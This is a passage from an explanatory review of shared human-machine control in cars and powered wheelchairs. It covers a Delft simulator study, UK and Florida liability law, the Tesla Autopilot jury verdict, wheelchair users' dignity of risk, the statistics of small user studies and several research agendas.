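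*Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the tracking condition to all the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, which would include an oncoming driver's interest in staying alive. A car could therefore satisfy the condition while preventing its own driver from overtaking on a blind bend. However, designers still have to decide whose reasons should prevail, and the condition does not give them a rule for doing so.

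Suppose the camera misses the motorcyclist and the car starts to pull in too early. If the driver can see the motorcycle, knows that the system sometimes misses motorcycles and can easily turn the wheel, the driver is responsible. If the carmaker advertised that the system detects motorcycles, or made its steering too strong for the driver to overcome, the people who made those decisions are at least partly responsible. If the car swerves too late for anyone to react, the driver is not responsible, and the next question is who judged the software ready for the road.

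The tracing condition requires only one person, so a company could name the driver every time, which would recreate Elish's crumple zone. To prevent this, someone has to check that the driver had the knowledge and ability to change the outcome. The condition also does not specify how to divide responsibility when several people had both.

### The Delft motorcycle experiment

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology used a similar maneuver to test whether drivers feel they have meaningful control. They put 24 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel that a motor could turn. The car traveled at a fixed 50 kilometers per hour on a rural road, and participants had no pedals. They had to steer into the opposite lane to pass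 vehicles moving at 40 kilometers per hour, then return before oncoming traffic arrived.

After practice and one manual run, each person drove eight runs of about 100 seconds with automation, four with haptic shared control and four with traded control. In the traded mode, the automation disengaged when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-meters of torque, and gradually re-engaged after the torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

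Every automated run included a silent failure, in which the automation steered toward a motorcyclist and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened. The researchers had told participants that the system could make dangerous errors. After each run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

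| Measure | Haptic mode compared with traded mode | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | Planned |
| Driver's maximum torque | Lower | Planned |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Planned |
| Number of interventions | Higher | Planned |
| Conflict between the two torques | No clear difference | Planned |
| Ratings of control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust | Higher | Exploratory |
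| Ratings of being understood and being responsible | No clear difference | Exploratory |

The haptic mode looks better in this table, but some of the comparisons are less direct than they seem because George and colleagues counted reactions and interventions differently in the two modes. They counted a reaction in the haptic mode when the driver's torque began to conflict with the motor's, and in the traded mode when authority shifted to the driver. The longer time to collision is stronger evidence because they calculated it the same way in both modes. The higher ratings came from an exploratory analysis with no correction for multiple comparisons, so they need confirmation.

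Participants felt less understood by the car in runs where their steering torque conflicted more with the motor's. This was the only one of 15 predicted links between driving data and ratings that the study confirmed. With 15 tests, at least one is fairly likely to look significant by chance, but this result's p-value of 0.001 is low enough to pass a strict correction (0.05 ÷ 15 = 0.0033). Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later felt that they had more control, but that result's p-value of 0.014 would not pass the same correction.

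The car's software followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, so the car did not understand anyone. People apparently felt understood when the motor opposed them less. This is useful for making a car pleasant to drive, but a driver's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that the car satisfies the tracking condition. A carmaker could improve the feeling by softening the steering, and the software would still be just as likely to fail to detect a motorcycle.

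Participants felt quite responsible in both modes, though some said they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a movement or when they were not physically steering. George and colleagues suggest that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even though the system might limit their ability to prevent a crash. A driver's acceptance of blame therefore does not show that the blame is fair.

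The participants were students and researchers at the university, aged 23 to 36. They faced no real danger, and failures happened in every run, whereas drivers on real roads may go months without one. The controllers were deliberately simple, with no takeover requests in the traded mode and no adaptation to the driver in the haptic mode. George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about the two modes.

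### Who answers for the driving

In ordinary driver assistance, the driver is legally responsible for the whole task. The Florida court's order cites guidance from SAE, an engineering standards body, that the driver must brake, accelerate and steer as if the system were off. This rule is easy to apply after a crash because police do not have to work out which command moved the wheel. But it is also the rule most likely to make drivers responsible for errors they had no time to correct.

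Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" of a car that the government has authorized to drive itself generally commits no offense if the car drives badly. The user-in-charge is someone in the car who is in a position to control it but is not doing so while the self-driving feature is on. The law firm SHMA explains that each of these cars must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how it drives.

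The immunity does not cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse being drunk or unlicensed. It also ends if the car asks the user to take over and the user does not do so in time. For example, if the user has ten seconds to respond and the car runs a red light after eight, the user still has immunity. If the car runs the light after twelve seconds, the user can face prosecution as a driver who did nothing to stop the car, unless the car itself broke certain conditions of its authorization.

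The Act also protects people who take over while the car is making a mistake. If the car swerves toward a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel just before the collision, the user is not guilty of an offense that results from the swerve, as long as their driving after taking over was reasonably careful and competent. To claim immunity, the user must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so the case could depend on the car's records.

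These rules suit traded control much better than shared control. Someone who steers together with the software is controlling the car, so they apparently would not count as a user-in-charge. That person would legally be an ordinary driver, even if the software contributed most of the torque. The user-in-charge rules did not take effect when the Act became law in 2024.

Florida legislators considered a bill in 2026 to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. Only in narrow circumstances would it have allowed punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company rather than compensate the victim. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee on March 13. Florida's general law on defective products still applies, and the Key Largo case went to trial under that law.

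### A jury divides the fault

McGee had settled separately with the victims' side, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment Opinion* explains the two main claims about the car's design. One was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this county road.

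The other claim was that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive. If a driver ignored its warnings, the car recorded a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the final trip. One of the victims' experts argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and the victims' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted without Autopilot too.

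Judge Beth Bloom thought that admitting to unsafe driving did not automatically make McGee solely responsible, particularly since McGee had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the court ordered Tesla to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune reports that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

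The same percentages could have led to a very different result if McGee had sued. A driver with $1 million in losses who was 67% at fault would receive $330,000 in a state that simply reduces the award by the driver's share but, according to Marquette's account, would receive nothing in most states. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's own driver, so the law gives carmakers less financial reason to prevent these more common deaths than to prevent the deaths of other people.

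Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group that filed a brief supporting Tesla, argues against the punitive damages. It says Tesla followed industry standards, worked to reduce misuse and bore less fault than the driver, and that large penalties discourage companies from developing safety technology. A company could behave recklessly and still contribute less to a crash than a distracted driver, so the driver's larger share of fault does not by itself rule out punitive damages. But following industry standards and improving warnings are relevant to whether Tesla was reckless, and the jury made no specific findings on that point.

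Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla, lists the case as pending. Even if the verdict stands, another jury could divide the fault differently on similar facts. The case shows that a court can assign fault to others besides the person in the driver's seat, although the verdict came more than six years after the crash.

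### A wheelchair user's right to take risks

McGee's decisions put strangers in danger, but a wheelchair user's decisions often put mainly the user at risk. A chair and user with a combined weight of 200 kilograms have 64 joules of kinetic energy at 0.8 meters per second. A two-ton car at 62 miles per hour has about 12,000 times as much. The chair can still knock over a child, but if it tips on a curb, the user, who chose to go there, is the person most likely to get hurt.

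People who can walk take small risks all day without asking permission, such as stepping off high curbs, crossing wet grass and squeezing past furniture. Disability advocates use the phrase "dignity of risk" for the idea that disabled people should have the same freedom. If a wheelchair blocks every movement that might cause a fall, its user may be safer but unable to visit a friend whose house has a steep ramp.

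Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, discuss a related problem: some devices, such as exoskeletons and electrical muscle stimulators, can move a person's body so forcefully that resisting is difficult or impossible in the moment. A wheelchair that will not move can have a similar effect, because its user may have no other way to leave. Mueller and colleagues also draw on disability studies to warn that many systems have built-in assumptions about normal strength and mobility.

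The case for intervention is strongest when the user does not know about the danger or has no time to respond. If the chair stops at a step the user hasn't seen, it is probably doing what the user would want. If the user has seen the step and wants to go down it, stopping the chair overrides their decision. The tracking condition supports this distinction if a person's wish to take a risk counts as a relevant reason. Under Abbink and colleagues' rule, users can override assistance only when safety is not at stake, so the chair would stop in both cases.

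A designer could have the chair stop at the step, explain the danger and continue if the user repeats the command. Near other people, the chair could keep the limit in place, since the user cannot accept a risk on their behalf. As with other overrides, a tremor or a misread brain signal could trigger this one by accident, and some users have cognitive impairments that make it hard to judge the danger. Users with either problem might do better with limits agreed in advance, perhaps with a therapist, and reviewed as their abilities change.

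This arrangement also affects who is responsible for an injury. If the chair gives an accurate warning and the user deliberately continues, the user has accepted the risk of a fall. The maker would still be responsible if the brakes failed on the way down. It would also share responsibility if the chair wrongly blocked a command to move and left its user in the path of a car.

Fear of lawsuits could lead makers to set the limits too cautiously. A fall leads to an injury report and perhaps a claim, but usually no one records the outings that the chair prevented, so a chair could appear to become safer simply because its user goes out less. If users agree, makers could record how often the chair refuses a command and ask users which refusals they wanted.

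## How shared control is tested, and the research agenda

Most of the evidence on shared control comes from short experiments, and the choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In the CoNav Chair trial, people finished the course much faster with shared control than with a joystick alone, but the chair was about as fast when it drove itself, so sharing added almost no speed over autonomous driving. Without the autonomous comparison, the experimenters might have credited the time saved to sharing.

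### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares shared control with manual control to see whether the machine helps, and with full automation to see whether the person adds anything. It also compares shared control with traded control to see whether the person and the machine need to act at the same time or could take turns.

If each participant tries all four methods, practice and tiredness can favor some methods over others, depending on the order. There are 24 possible orders, but experimenters need only four of them to put every method first, second, third and last equally often. The number of participants must be divisible by four, so 8 or 12 would work but 10 would not.

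The participants should also resemble the people who will use the system. Abbink and colleagues note that tests of surgical robots can give different results with surgeons than with laypeople, and argue that the effect on patients should matter more than gains in accuracy or precision.

Finally, a fair test includes situations that the designers did not plan for. If a wheelchair helps its user reach doors on a preset list, experimenters should also ask people to drive somewhere else in the room. Otherwise, the results may overstate how useful the chair would be at home.

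### Three axioms and a self-criticism

Abbink and colleagues proposed three principles for designing and testing shared control, which they call axioms. In plain words, they are:

1. **Each side should perceive the other's influence directly.** A driver should feel the automation's disagreement through the steering wheel before the car turns. Designers should reduce conflicts by modeling the machine's behavior on people's, and should give the person time to influence it. A brain-controlled wheelchair, for example, should announce a turn early enough for its user to overrule it.
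2. **Shared control is most useful in particular circumstances.** It helps safety most where conditions can quickly go beyond what the machine was designed for and the person must adapt fast. It helps performance most where the person's abilities are the main limit and the machine can make up for them.
3. **Tests should go beyond the machine's limits.** They should cover the full range of realistic situations in which people may use it, including those it handles badly because of its hardware, its cost or a company's policy.

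The second axiom is a prediction that tests following the third could show to be wrong. Few experimenters had run such tests by 2018. Abbink and colleagues admit that they and other groups had often taken a "rather self-confirming approach", testing a system only on the task it was designed for. In Griffiths and Gillespie's simulator study, testing this narrowly would have missed the extra collisions with obstacles that the automation could not detect.

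Studies should also test the alternatives to shared control in conditions that suit them. In the Minneapolis study, drivers preferred a haptic gas pedal to a cruise control that kept switching off in dense traffic. Dense traffic was a realistic test of the cruise control's limits, but a full comparison would also include an open highway, where it could work for an hour without interruption.

Nobody can test every situation. A practical compromise is to start with conditions the machine is known to handle poorly, such as low sun for a camera, and introduce some of them without warning during the experiment.

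### How robotics researchers test their systems

For their 2026 survey, Hagenow and colleagues also counted the participants in each of the 195 papers. Forty-one had fewer than two, which usually meant the researchers had run no user study or had only demonstrated the system themselves. The other papers had a median of 10 participants. Some of the small studies used experts such as surgeons, who are hard to recruit.

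The survey covers two robotics journals and one conference. It leaves out the main conference on human-robot interaction, where user studies may be larger, so these figures may not represent the whole field.

The most common measure was the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Researchers also measured tracking error, effort, success rate and completion time, and many invented measures for their own task, which makes results hard to compare. If one team's robot arm cuts the time to pick up a cup by 20%, and another's cuts the time to open a drawer by 30%, the second arm is not necessarily better.

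A benchmark, or standard set of tasks and measures, would help. Hagenow and colleagues found only a few for shared control, mostly for specialized uses. One tests how fast and accurately people can reach a target, and another, Assistive Gym, provides simulated care tasks. A general benchmark is difficult to create because it has to include a person, and people vary and learn.

### What ten people can and cannot show

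Suppose ten people drive a wheelchair course with and without assistance, and the time saved varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. The table shows how likely a standard statistical test is to detect the benefit at the usual 5% significance level.

| True average saving | Chance of detecting it with 10 people | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 80% | 10 |
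| 8 s | 62% | 15 |
| 5 s | 29% | 34 |
| 2 s | 9% | 199 |

A study with ten participants can detect a large, consistent benefit, but it will usually miss a moderate one. A statistically non-significant result from such a small study is therefore weak evidence that two designs perform equally well.

Small studies can also exaggerate benefits. If the true saving is 5 seconds, a study of ten people would need an average saving of about 7.2 seconds to reach significance. Journals that publish mainly significant results would then report savings at least 40% too large.

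Preferences have the same problem. If eight out of ten people prefer one design, the result could still be chance (p = 0.11). Nine out of ten would be significant.

The most serious limitation is that small experiments can't show that accidents are rare. If none of ten people crashes, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that fewer than one user in 100 would crash, experimenters would need to test about 300 people and see no crashes. Having ten people drive the course 30 times each would not be enough, because it would reveal little about how other people drive.

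Small studies are useful for finding design faults. If a confusing display misleads one user in five, there is an 89% chance that it will mislead at least one of ten participants. Ten people may therefore be enough to improve a prototype, but not to show that the finished product is safe.

### How researchers test shared control in cars

*A review of shared control in automated vehicles* covers 20 studies published between 2017 and August 2022, all with at least five real drivers. The studies had 15 drivers on average and 48 at most.

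Of the comparisons, 29% were with manual driving and another 29% were with simpler shared control, in which the automation's authority stayed fixed. Only 3% were with full automation. A single study compared shared control with traded control, although de Winter and Abbink's debate is about that comparison.

All the studies used a driving simulator except one from 2022, which used a real car. Simulators let experimenters stage crashes safely, but the simulated automation usually has perfect sensors. The reviewers suggest that the perfect sensors are why none of the studies adjusted the automation's authority to its own reliability, as a real car might have to do in fog.

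Only 35% of the studies measured safety objectively, for example by counting collisions or lane departures. The drivers' average age was about 29, and the reviewers found that researchers had not addressed drivers over 60. Steering support might help older drivers, but they might also find it harder to overcome a strong motor.

All 16 studies that tested for statistical significance reported at least one significant result. If each had made a single comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 16 would have found one only about 3% of the time. The success rate was probably this high because the studies measured many things, or because journals were less likely to publish studies without significant results.

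The 2026 Delft motorcycle experiment filled two of these gaps by comparing haptic with traded control and making the automation fail, but it again tested young people in a simulator.

### Comparing a wheelchair with a car

Even with better experiments, engineers need a way to tell which results from one field might apply in another. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Cimolino and Graham (2022) classify 55 systems from six fields: games, driving, creative work, mobility aids, remotely operated robots and surgery. They describe each system using four questions, which they call a "dimension space". The table gives the answers for a powered wheelchair that blends the user's commands with a path planner's, and for two driver-assistance systems.

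| Question | Powered wheelchair | Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot | Volvo's Lane Keeping Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the automation's role? | Supports the user | Does tasks the driver delegates | Supports the driver |
| Who corrects whom? | Automation corrects the user | Driver corrects the automation | Each corrects the other |
| Who responds to whose commands? | Automation interprets the user's | Neither responds to the other's | Each responds to the other's |
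| How does the system settle on one command? | Combines both | Selects one | Combines both |

The wheelchair and Tesla's Autopilot differ on all four questions. The wheelchair's designers expected the user to make mistakes, while Autopilot relies on the driver to catch its mistakes. Researchers could therefore learn little about this wheelchair from how well drivers supervise Autopilot.

For one racing game in the survey, the four questions have the same answers as for the wheelchair. The game assists players as they steer, and designers use similar help to let players of different abilities compete. Cimolino and Graham suggest that wheelchair users, like players, may find such help useful but intrusive. They could not easily check this, because many wheelchair evaluations had not included disabled people. The evaluations they cite as examples of this cover six of the nine mobility aids in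 their survey.

The scheme can also help designers find new designs. It allows 160 combinations of answers, and the 55 systems use only 28 of them. Some of the unused combinations may be impractical, but others may be ideas that nobody has tried.

The classification leaves out how strongly and how accurately the automation acts. Two lane-keeping systems can get the same four answers even if one applies a gentle torque and the other applies a torque that is almost impossible to overcome. The classification also uses a broader definition of shared control than Abbink and colleagues do. Theirs would exclude Navigate on Autopilot because the driver and the automation take turns.

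### Six research agendas

Researchers have published several lists of what the field should do next. An early one is *Towards a Modeling Framework for Shared Control Cyber Physical Systems*, a position paper by Velin Dimitrov that followed a 2013 workshop. Dimitrov wanted a model that engineers could use for any shared-control system, with common measures of trust, performance, control effort and efficiency. The paper sketches a model for comparing space, disaster-response and assistive robots, but gives no way to calculate the measures.

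*Science of design for societal-scale cyber-physical systems* (Sztipanovits, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2019) examines systems that affect whole communities, using the example of navigation software that sends drivers around a traffic jam. The drivers save time, but people on formerly quiet streets get more noise, pollution and risk of accidents. The paper calls for engineers to build software that can follow different local policies, so that the software company does not settle such conflicts alone.

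They propose four tools:

- **Incentives** that encourage people to act in ways that benefit everyone.
- **Automatic conflict resolution.** A car entering a city's traffic system would negotiate which goals take priority, then get its original priorities back when it leaves. This could let a passenger's medical emergency outrank the smooth flow of traffic.
- **Design software that builds in policies**, such as a rule about who may read a driver's toll payments.
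- **Audits** that use recorded data to find out why a system failed and who is responsible.

*Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2020) gives designers a method for specifying a person's part in a system before they build it. For a planned takeover in a self-driving car, designers first list the basic steps of the transfer. They then add steps to get the driver's attention and explain what is happening, and a fallback if something goes wrong.

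In this method, designers decide how much attention each step needs before they choose a sound, light or vibration. This matters because two of the method's four principles, getting the user's attention and not being obtrusive, can conflict. Gil and colleagues recommend testing these choices with quick prototypes, since changing a finished car is much more expensive.

Damm and colleagues (2024) set twelve requirements for a general model of people and machines working together. Besides the beliefs described earlier, the model should represent uncertainty, temporary alliances and the reasons for an action. Engineers should be able to use the model to analyze an incident before, during and after it happens.

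Hagenow and colleagues make five recommendations. Besides benchmarks, they want systems that accept more varied kinds of human input, stay safe while they learn, handle unfamiliar tasks, and make better use of generative models. They suggest building future robot models with an explicit way to ask for help and reliable estimates of their own confidence, instead of adding them afterward.

The most recent agenda concerns devices that move a person's body. For their 2026 paper, Mueller and colleagues held a five-day workshop where 24 experts listed 118 problems and grouped them into ten "grand challenges", meaning important problems that may take about ten years to solve. The challenges cover technology, design, users and ethics. Recurring concerns in the research behind them include keeping people's sense of control, avoiding over-reliance and allowing for differences between bodies.

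The table sets out the main demands, what has happened since, and a result that would count as progress.

| Demand | Made by | What has followed | What would count as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common models and measures | Dimitrov; Hagenow and colleagues | The dimension space and a few specialized benchmarks | Separate laboratories rank the same designs in the same order |
| Software that follows local policies and allows audits | Sztipanovits and colleagues | Damm and colleagues' model, by some of the same researchers, includes laws and customs | One program obeys two countries' rules after a change of settings, and outsiders can confirm this from its records |
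| Early specification of the person's part | Gil and colleagues | UN Regulation 157 now requires takeover requests and a fallback in some cars | Prototype tests predict the problems that drivers later have with the finished car |
| A general model of people and machines | Damm and colleagues | The cockpit case study and a preliminary analysis of its hazards, both by the same group | The model reveals a dangerous misunderstanding before an accident does |
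| Safe learning and timely requests for help | Hagenow and colleagues | Early methods that ask for help when a model is uncertain | A robot stays within its safety limits after a bad demonstration, and asks for help before most failures but seldom otherwise |
| Bodily control that respects the user | Mueller and colleagues | Too recent to judge | People with different bodies can stop or refuse the device throughout months of daily use |

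Progress on common measures has been slow. More than a decade after the 2013 workshop, Hagenow and colleagues still found that tasks, measures and study designs varied greatly. Auditing also needs much improvement, because Tesla can redact the description of a fatal crash from a public report.

### Where the agendas disagree

The agendas differ on how general a solution should be. Dimitrov wanted one framework for every field, while Hagenow and colleagues suggest a separate benchmark for each way a system can help its user. A benchmark for saving time, for example, could include a second task for the person to do while the robot works. A benchmark for helping one person direct many robots could measure how many that person can manage. Separate benchmarks look more achievable, because neither test would be much use for a wheelchair that corrects its user's steering.

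A deeper disagreement is over what engineers can express in formal rules. Sztipanovits and colleagues' main hypothesis is that formal rules can express the social differences that matter to a system's design. This is plausible for a speed limit or a privacy law. Mueller and colleagues draw on research that treats control partly as an experience that people interpret for themselves. A rule could require an exoskeleton to stop within half a second of a command, but its user might still feel pushed around.

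The agendas also concern different users. Damm and colleagues' requirements are for trained operators. Hagenow and colleagues want robots that everyday users find intuitive, though they also recommend some training.

Researchers also disagree about how much they can learn before a system goes into use. Gil and colleagues focus on early prototypes. Sztipanovits and colleagues argue that no assessment can be conclusive for systems that people keep connecting to new devices and using in new places, so engineers must also monitor them in operation. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because a prototype can show that drivers misunderstand a warning, but a failure that happens once in a million trips will probably appear only in records from the road.

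Long-term monitoring could also show how people and adaptive machines change each other, which short experiments cannot. But its records could also reveal where someone goes, when they are at home and how their health is changing. Sztipanovits and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between monitoring and privacy. For a wheelchair, one compromise would be to keep the detailed records on the chair and let the user decide which parts to share with researchers.
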